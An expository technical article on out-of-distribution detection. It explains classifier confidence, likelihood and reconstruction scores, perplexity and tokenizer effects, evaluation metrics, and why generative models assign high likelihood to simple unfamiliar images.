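# Out-of-distribution scores from likelihood, reconstruction error and perplexity

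## What is an out-of-distribution score, and how is one judged?

An input to a trained machine-learning model is in-distribution if it comes from the probability distribution that produced the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. OOD detectors try to identify OOD inputs by giving each input a single number, called an OOD score, which is higher when the input is more likely to be OOD. The neighbouring fields of anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition study much the same problem. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields developed with little exchange between them.

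Most training makes a closed-world assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as past ones, but this assumption fails in deployment. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier has no category for faces, so unless something rejects the picture, it returns the name of a dish, and that output looks like any other. The problem is more serious for a self-driving car that meets an object absent from its training data. The car should warn the driver and hand over control, which requires detecting that the object is unfamiliar.

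*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a benchmark for image classifiers, defines an OOD distribution strictly, as one that puts nearly all its probability mass where the training distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars meet that standard relative to a dataset of labelled animals. Everyday usage is looser and allows the two distributions to overlap, in which case no score can be right every time. For example, if familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow an equally wide curve centred on 2, a measurement of 1 is equally probable under both.

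### Why a classifier's own confidence falls short

The cheapest OOD score comes from the classifier itself. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, usually called the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline detector, with lower confidence giving a higher OOD score. They found that OOD inputs tend to receive lower confidence than familiar ones. But the confidence can be badly misleading if taken literally. A classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. This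 is partly because the exponential in the formula turns a modest lead among the logits into a large lead in probability.

Two years later, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the problem is inherent in ReLU networks, a very common type that replaces negative internal values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As almost any input $x$ is scaled up by a growing factor $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, because the regions are convex and finite in number. There, the logit with the steepest slope in that direction eventually exceeds all the others by a margin that grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the softmax confidence tends to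 1. The theorem assumes only that no two classes have identical slopes in that region, which is almost always true of an ordinarily trained network.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so images can't be scaled up without limit and the theorem does not strictly cover them. But the experiments suggest that classifiers can still be overconfident on images unlike their training data. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST classifier and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. When they then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, more than 98% still received over 95% confidence. The problem was milder with real photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80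 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Better classifiers still have this problem. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier whose median confidence on its evaluation images exceeded 0.99999, and attributes overconfidence to a model's quality rather than its number of classes. A remedy that *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes as widely adopted is to add stand-in OOD inputs to the training set and penalise confident predictions on them. How well this works depends on the stand-ins. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way on noise images, including noise altered to raise its confidence, its average confidence on ordinary noise dropped from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes, its average confidence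 was still 0.76.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no such repair can succeed in general. Confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another, not whether it belongs to any of them. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, and an airplane that shares one of those features gets a confident label. Conversely, a photograph like those in the training data may get low confidence if it contains several objects, because several labels fit. Li and colleagues concede that maximum softmax probability remains highly competitive on benchmarks, so their argument is more about what the score can guarantee than how it usually performs.

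### Bishop's proposal and two families of scores

An older idea does not use the classifier to score inputs. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* addressed the difficulty, in industrial applications, of showing that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error. His remedy was to fit a probability density $p(x)$ to the training inputs and reject any new input at which that density is low, and he tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) give the intuition that the classifier probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to make a reliable decision there.

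Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, state the rule precisely. It accepts $x$ when $p(x) > \lambda$, with the cut-off $\lambda$ chosen so that the accepted region holds a set share of the probability mass, say 95%. Infinitely many regions hold 95% of the mass, and thresholding the density selects the smallest. This choice assumes something about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) makes the assumption explicit. If the density of novel inputs were known, the best possible test would compare the two densities by their ratio, $p_{\text{data}}(x) / p_{\text{novel}}(x)$. Thresholding $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ alone gives the same decisions only if $p_{\text{novel}}(x)$ is constant, meaning that novel inputs are spread evenly over the space, which real ones seldom are.

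Density scores follow directly from this proposal. The score is the negative log-likelihood, $S(x) = -\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ comes from a deep generative model, a neural network that learns the distribution of its inputs. An autoregressive model predicts each element of an input from the elements before it and multiplies the probabilities. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps data to simple noise, which gives an exact density. A variational autoencoder generates an input from a short random code and gives a lower bound on the likelihood. Language models are mostly autoregressive, and perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly they predict a text, is a density score. Density scores have a well-known defect on images. Nalisnick and colleagues found that all three kinds of model, when trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs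 they were trained on.

Reconstruction scores measure how badly a model reproduces the input, without estimating a density. The standard model is an autoencoder, which compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and the rebuilt version. Salehi and colleagues name two assumptions behind this score: the network must rebuild new normal inputs as precisely as it does its training data, and it must rebuild abnormal inputs less precisely. Neither always holds. For instance, an image rebuilt perfectly except for a one-pixel shift already has a large error. A similar score uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator learns to produce samples that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. The score is the distance between the input and the closest output the generator can produce. Researchers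 have derived both density-based and reconstruction scores from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data.

### From a score to a decision

A detector flags an input as OOD when its score $S(x)$ is at or above a threshold $\lambda$. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

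Suppose that five in-distribution inputs have scores of 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, and five OOD inputs have scores of 1.7, 2.8, 3.3, 4.0 and 4.5 (all invented). Three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | OOD inputs flagged | In-distribution inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 2.8 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 1.7 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Researchers often fix the detection rate at 95% and report the false positive rate at that level (FPR95). With only five OOD inputs, a detection rate of at least 95% requires detecting all five, so the threshold has to drop to 1.7 and the FPR95 is 60%. Most of that 60% is due to a single OOD input with a low score.

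The other common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. The five OOD and five in-distribution scores form 25 pairs. The OOD score of 1.7 exceeds two in-distribution scores, 2.8 exceeds four, and the remaining three exceed all five, so the AUROC is (2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 25 = 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

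An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards. When Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images to raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, maximum softmax probability separated them from real test images with an AUROC of 0.035. A score can also rank inputs well even when its values seem implausible. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the digit classifier that gave noise 91% confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to receive even higher confidence.

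Published figures can be hard to compare because papers disagree about which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, as in the calculation above. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. On the ten invented scores, that figure is 40% instead of 60%. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues found an average above 60% for confidence and related scores across 14 models, so on average the detectors accepted most of the OOD images as in-distribution.

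AUROC also ignores how common OOD inputs are, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that it can look too optimistic when they are rare. For example, the threshold of 2.8 gives 80% detection and 20% false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, the detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 198 of the other 990, so about 4% of its alarms are correct. The area under the precision-recall curve reflects how rare OOD inputs are, because precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

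An operator can set the false positive rate in advance using only in-distribution data. A threshold that 5% of held-out in-distribution inputs exceed will produce false alarms at about that rate. Measuring the detection rate requires OOD examples, and the result holds only for inputs like those examples. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) includes among its measures the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which is closer to what an operator with a limited tolerance for false alarms wants to know.

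### Near and far, background and semantic

Benchmarks call OOD inputs near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they hardly resemble it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because its pictures also show everyday objects, but from other classes. They count pictures of house numbers as far-OOD. Text inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on *Wall Street Journal* articles. The tagger's confidence separated weblog posts, which are close in style to newspaper prose, from these articles with an AUROC of only 0.61. For tweets, which are less similar to the articles, the AUROC was 0.80.

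Far-OOD images are not always easier to detect than near-OOD ones. *AOE* (2026) reports results for maximum softmax probability on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. With CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average AUROC was 0.88 for near-OOD images and 0.91 for far-OOD ones, and the FPR95 was 48% and 32% respectively. With CIFAR-100 classifiers, the AUROC was slightly higher for near-OOD images, at 0.80 compared with 0.78 for far-OOD ones. For ImageNet, the benchmark's designers found the thousand classes too varied to sort other datasets by meaning, so they grouped those datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The "near" label there therefore partly reflects difficulty.

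Out-of-distribution inputs also differ in what has changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of an input into semantic features, which depend on its label, and background features, which do not. A semantic shift brings new classes or meanings. For example, a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers, or, in an example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a vision system is shown a bicycle, which is not one of its categories. A background shift changes the style, domain or surface statistics but not the classes, as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews, or a driving system trained by day has to work at night. Vision researchers usually call this covariate shift. The distinction between semantic and background shift is related to the one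 between near-OOD and far-OOD, at least in the original *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark, where near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their classes and far-OOD datasets also differ plainly in style.

Benchmarks disagree on whether a detector should flag a background shift. Zhang and colleagues classify a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution, because "dog" is still the right answer, and their harder "full-spectrum" tests count flagging it as a mistake. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* counts book reviews as OOD for a classifier of film reviews, even though both use much the same words of praise. The choice matters more for density scores than for classifier confidence. Background features are by definition independent of the label, so an ideal classifier's confidence does not respond to them, whereas a density covers every feature of the input. Flagging the blurry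 dog based on its density therefore counts as an error under the first convention and as a correct detection under the second.

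## How is perplexity a density-based score?

A language model assigns a probability to any text, and perplexity is that probability rescaled for the text's length. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary size at around 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each position, an autoregressive language model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

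$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right) = p(x)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text these probabilities (invented):

| Token | Probability | Negative log2 (bits) |
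|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2 |
| Third | 0.125 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1 |

The product is 1/128, or $2^{-7}$, so the text takes 7 bits to encode, or 1.75 bits per token. The perplexity is $2^{1.75}$, about 3.36. Natural logarithms give the same perplexity, because the base of the exponential changes with the base of the logarithm.

A perplexity of 3.36 means that, on average, the model predicted the text as well as if it were choosing evenly among 3.36 tokens at each step. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives three reference points. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every actual token a probability of 1, equals the vocabulary size if the model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, and is infinite if even one actual token gets a probability of 0. In practice, language models give every token at least a little probability.

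Aboulalaâ shows that fitting a language model by maximum likelihood minimises the negative log-probability of the training texts, summed over their tokens. The logarithm of an input's perplexity is therefore the model's training loss per token on that input. A low perplexity means that the text is typical of what the model learned, not that it is true or correct. A false sentence in ordinary prose can have a lower perplexity than a true one in unfamiliar notation.

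### The same quantity for images

Researchers who model images usually report bits per dimension, the negative log2 likelihood divided by the number of values in the image:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x)$$

Bits per dimension is log2 of the perplexity, with pixel values in place of tokens. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so the number of dimensions $d$ is 3,072, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 levels scores 8 bits per dimension, which is a perplexity of 256. A model that scores 3 bits per dimension on an image has a perplexity of 8 and assigns the whole image a probability of $2^{-9216}$.

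The match is exact for an autoregressive model that predicts discrete pixel values. Language models also assign probability mass to discrete sequences, so perplexity is a density score only in a loose sense. A normalizing flow gives a true density, whose value depends on the units. For instance, dividing every pixel value by 256 lowers the flow's bits per dimension by 8. The ranking of images stays the same because every image's score shifts by the same amount.

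### Bishop's rule, averaged over length

Bishop's rule rejects an input when $p(x)$ is below a fixed cut-off. All CIFAR-10 images have the same number of values, so dividing by $d$ doesn't change their order, and a threshold on bits per dimension is Bishop's rule exactly. Texts vary in length. Since $\mathrm{PPL}(x) = p(x)^{-1/n}$, a detector that flags texts with a perplexity above $c$ is flagging those for which

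$$p(x) < c^{-n}$$

This is Bishop's rule with a cut-off that shrinks by a factor of $c$ with each extra token. The cut-off $c^{-n}$ is the probability that a text of $n$ tokens would have if each token were chosen uniformly from $c$ options, so the detector accepts a text only if the model gives it at least that probability.

Without this adjustment, the score would mostly measure length. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that a model will inevitably give *War and Peace* a much smaller likelihood than the novella *The Little Prince*. Suppose that five random words have a negative log-likelihood of 10 bits each and that a 1,000-token news article averages 3 bits per token. The totals are 50 and 3,000 bits, so a threshold on total likelihood would flag the article first. Perplexity is 1,024 for the random words and 8 for the article, so it correctly ranks the random words as more unusual.

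*MARS* (2024), which scores the reliability of generated answers, notes that the length-normalized probability is no longer a probability distribution. For example, with a vocabulary of two equally likely tokens, each of the 16 possible four-token texts has a probability of 1/16, and these add up to 1. The normalized value of each text is 1/2, and these add up to 8. Bishop's rule accepts the smallest set that holds a given share of the probability mass. A threshold on perplexity therefore loses this property when texts vary in length.

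Averaging does not remove every effect of length. The first few tokens of a text are often harder to predict, because the model has little context for them, and they make up a larger share of a short text. For this reason, *Ask a Local* (2025), a method for finding invented statements in a model's answers, leaves out up to the first five tokens of the question when it uses the question as a baseline. Short texts also have noisier averages. If a token's negative log-probability has a standard deviation of 3 bits, and the tokens are roughly independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1 bit over nine tokens and 0.1 bits over 900. A threshold set 1 bit above the usual average would then flag many ordinary nine-token messages but almost no ordinary 900-token documents.

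*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) raises a similar concern about scores for generated text, that dividing by length can overcorrect and penalise short sequences. But some correction usually helps. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), length normalization improved the detection of errors and of OOD inputs in machine translation and speech recognition in all cases but one. The exception was probably because averaging hid a single badly predicted token in a long output. Averaging can hide short anomalies in an input in the same way.

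### Why the tokenizer matters

The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. Suppose a second tokenizer splits the example text into two longer tokens, and a model using it gives them probabilities of 0.125 and 0.0625. Both models assign the text the same probability, so the total is still 7 bits, but the average is now 3.5 bits per token and the perplexity is about 11.3 instead of 3.36.

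Comparing the perplexity of models with different tokenizers can be misleading. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) tests a new way of building a tokenizer's vocabulary. The new tokenizer reduced test perplexity by 12.3%, from 323.71 to 283.85, but reduced bits per character by only 0.9%. Most of the apparent gain came from splitting the text into slightly more tokens.

The problem remains even when an OOD detector uses one model and one tokenizer, as it normally does, because the tokenizer splits familiar and unfamiliar text differently. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual method of building a vocabulary, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that was rare in the data stay split into many short pieces.

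*Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows how far this can distort perplexity. It ran GPT-2, a model trained on English, on the same sentences in four languages. The total cost is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Language | Perplexity | Average total cost per sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 99.34 |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 277.67 |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 251.00 |
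| Russian | 9.45 | 248.56 |

English has the highest perplexity of the four languages, so the OOD ranking is backwards. GPT-2 had not learned Russian, since it picked the grammatical sentence in a pair 97% of the time in English but only 43% in Russian, where guessing gives 50%. An average English sentence has about 25 tokens and its Russian translation about 110, estimated by dividing the total negative log-likelihood by the average per token. The next small fragment of a Russian word is easier to predict than the next English word, so Russian has a lower negative log-likelihood per token, even though its total for the sentence is two and a half times as high.

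One remedy is to divide by a length that the tokenizer can't change. Bits per byte, for which *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) gives the conversion, divides the total by the number of bytes needed to store the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \text{bits per token}$$

If the example text takes up 10 bytes, both tokenizers give 0.7 bits per byte. This measure has its own bias across writing systems. *Apples to Apples?* notes that Khmer characters typically take three bytes and Latin ones take one, so the same total negative log-likelihood gives fewer bits per byte in Khmer. The paper instead compares the total negative log-likelihood of sentences with the same meaning. That works for evaluating models on translated test sets, but a detector has no translation of an incoming message to compare it with.

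Bits per byte also keeps some evidence that perplexity discards. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider an untrained model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Its perplexity equals the vocabulary size for every text, so perplexity can't rank inputs. Its bits per byte still vary, because they are proportional to the number of tokens per byte. This variation comes from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary was built from data and gives common strings short encodings. It can help with OOD detection, because heavy fragmentation is itself a sign that a text differs from the data behind the vocabulary.

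A perplexity threshold also applies only to the model it was set for. *Ask a Local* compares several models on the same answer, and their perplexities differ in scale because of their tokenizers, architectures and training data. It therefore rescales each model's values so that the question's tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Perplexity of an input, an output or a corpus

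Researchers apply the same formula to three kinds of text, and the OOD score is $\mathrm{PPL}(x)$ for one of them, the input given to the model. Computing this score requires no output from the model and no labels. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related use from 2023, in which a detector flagged adversarial prompts by looking for tokens with high perplexity.

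Their own experiments suggest caution in tracing a high score to a particular word. They compared prompts that differed in a few decisive tokens, such as "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help". On this kind of grammatical test, the decisive tokens accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity. Changing one word also changes the model's predictions for the words after it.

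The perplexity of an output $y$ given an input $x$ uses the probabilities $p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ and averages over the output's tokens only. People mainly use it to measure confidence in an answer. It resembles a classifier's softmax confidence more than a density, since it doesn't estimate how probable the input was. A familiar request such as "name an animal" has many good answers, so any one of them may get a low probability. A request to repeat a string of nonsense has one obvious answer, so the output can have a perplexity near 1 even though the input is very strange. Output perplexity can still serve as an indirect OOD score when unfamiliar inputs make the model less certain, as in the translation and speech recognition tests above.

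Corpus perplexity pools all the tokens in a test set and measures how well a model predicts that kind of text, so it gives little information about any single document. If the model's loss averages 8 bits per token on a 10-token message and 3 bits per token on the other 990 tokens in the corpus, the message has a perplexity of 256, but the corpus perplexity is about 8.3, compared with 8 without the message.

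A corpus can have high perplexity because the model is poor or because the corpus is unlike the model's training data. Serrano and colleagues note that perplexity should generally be lower the more the test data resemble the training data, and that a value very close to 1 is a reason to check whether the test text was in the training set. Researchers compare different models on the same corpus to measure model quality, and score different texts with the same model to measure how unfamiliar each text is.

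Bits per byte can be a weak guide even to the quality of language models when their tokenizers differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo took 85 versions of one network, each trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer, and compared their bits per byte on four benchmarks with their scores on the same benchmarks. The strongest correlation, on a set of mathematics problems, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

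## Why do generative models rate some unfamiliar inputs as more likely than their training data?

Nalisnick and colleagues obtained the best-known example with Glow, a normalizing flow for images. They trained one Glow model on the CIFAR-10 photographs and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then tested each model on new images from its own dataset and on images from a different one. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood:

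| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. For the CIFAR-10 model, its likelihoods correspond to a perplexity of about 11.0 per value for photographs and 5.2 for house numbers. The difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image.

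The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the house numbers, so a few odd images do not explain these averages. Stopping the training earlier would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in the other two kinds of model they tested, variational autoencoders and the autoregressive PixelCNN.

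The effect runs in one direction only. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report the AUROC of Glow's likelihood for pairs of datasets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs:

| Dataset A | Dataset B | Trained on A, B is OOD | Trained on B, A is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.055 | 0.991 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.999 |
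| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.133 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.529 | 0.691 |

Glow generally assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs or faces, even when it was trained on the photographs or faces. This makes it fail to flag house numbers as unfamiliar, but it detects photographs and faces almost perfectly after training on house numbers. Any explanation has to account for why the visually simpler images get the misleadingly high likelihoods.

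### The volume term and the spread of pixel values

A flow turns an image $x$ into an array of noise values $f(x)$ of the same size. The change-of-variables formula then gives the image's density:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's density and $p_Z$ is the density of the noise, usually a standard Gaussian. The last term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. In one dimension, if $f$ stretches a short interval around $x$ to ten times its length, the probability mass of the long interval has to fit into the short one, so the model's density at $x$ is ten times the noise density at $f(x)$.

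Nalisnick and colleagues computed the two terms separately for the CIFAR-10 model. The noise term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as a detector needs, but the volume term was so much higher that house numbers got the higher total likelihood. To test whether the volume term was the cause, they trained a version of Glow that stretches space by the same amount for every image, so that the volume term can't affect the ranking. House numbers still had the higher likelihood.

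For this constant-volume model they derived an approximate formula for the gap. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ another distribution with the same mean $x_0$, and let $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ be their covariance matrices. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around the mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\right\}$$

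The log-density of a Gaussian curves downwards, so in this model data with a smaller variance get a higher average log-likelihood. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, the variances summed over all pixels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the three colour channels of the house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same mean, so the house numbers lie closer to the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is higher. The formula gives the likelihood difference the same sign for practically any parameter values, which is consistent with the finding that neither earlier stopping nor model averaging removes the effect.

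Unfamiliar inputs can get a higher likelihood than training data because small advantages in each dimension add up. Suppose a model fits familiar values with a normal distribution of variance 4, and unfamiliar values have the same mean but a variance of 1. The average log-density of the unfamiliar values is then 0.54 bits higher than that of the familiar ones, or about 1,660 bits higher over 3,072 independent dimensions.

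As a further check, Nalisnick and colleagues pulled pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance. The likelihood of both photographs and house numbers rose. But they acknowledge that the approximation is crude. It also ignores how pixels vary together, which is a serious omission.

### Low entropy can outweigh a poor fit

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a more general account. For any distribution $Q$ and any model that gives all of $Q$'s samples some density,

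$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) - H(Q)$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ is the smallest average number of bits any model could use to encode samples from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative, is the average number of extra bits needed because the model is $p_\theta$ instead of $Q$. OOD data get a higher average likelihood than the training data whenever their entropy is low enough to make up for these extra bits.

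Figures from Nalisnick and colleagues give a rough estimate of both terms. A Glow model trained on house numbers encodes new house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy is at most that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs uses 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers, so at least 0.332 of those bits, or about 1,020 bits per image, come from the mismatch between model and data. This mismatch lowers the likelihood of house numbers considerably. But even when each dataset has its own Glow model, photographs take 1.407 bits per dimension more than house numbers. Subtracting the 0.332 bits leaves the observed gap of 1.075 bits per dimension in favor of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model.

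This also explains the asymmetry. Under a model trained on house numbers, the mismatch with the training data and the higher entropy of photographs both lower the photographs' likelihood. A dataset consisting of one plain grey image, by contrast, has zero entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model assigned such an image only 0.589 bits per dimension, about a sixth of the figure for photographs.

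The identity concerns averages, and a higher average does not by itself mean that most individual OOD images have a higher likelihood than in-distribution images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the log-likelihood of a random OOD image minus that of a random in-distribution image has a positive mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference is positive with a probability of at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. When the mean is four times the standard deviation, the OOD image has the higher likelihood in at least 93.75% of pairs.

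Entropy is hard to measure in high dimensions, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure it for image datasets. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the idea by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN house-number images, which raises their entropy, and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the amount of noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 1% of the pixel range, far too little to hide the digits. The result supports the entropy account but does not isolate the effect of entropy, because noise also changes the KL term and makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours.

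Entropy cannot be the only factor if house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs share no images. A perfect model of the photographs would then give house numbers a density of zero, and the KL term would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that the finite values seen in practice suggest some error in the fitted model.

### Simple images have high likelihoods

Entropy describes a whole distribution, whereas a detector scores one input at a time. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, measured the complexity of single images by compressing them without loss and dividing the compressed size by the number of values. They compared this measure with likelihoods from Glow and from PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. After training on CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ gave these results:

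| Test images | Bits per dimension | AUROC of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.83 | 0.013 |
| SVHN | 1.19 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 2.21 | 0.506 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.27 | 0.526 |
| CelebA | 2.42 | 0.624 |
| Traffic signs | 2.51 | 0.599 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 1.000 |

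Datasets with plainer-looking images tend to get higher likelihoods. Across all the datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed image size was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compression format. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78.

Serrà and colleagues conclude that compressed size alone would detect OOD images about as well as the likelihood does. That holds for house numbers, where compressed size had an AUROC of 0.077 and the PixelCNN++ likelihood 0.083. It holds less well for faces and traffic signs, where compressed size did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.36, while the likelihood reached 0.62 and 0.60. The likelihood evidently contains some information about the training data beyond the complexity of the image.

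Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on images of random noise. They divided each image into square blocks, replaced each block with its average, and repeated this with larger and larger blocks until the whole image was a single colour. The log-likelihood rose at each step. They attribute the rise to falling complexity, but averaging noise also pulls its values towards mid-grey, so the variance explanation predicts the same result.

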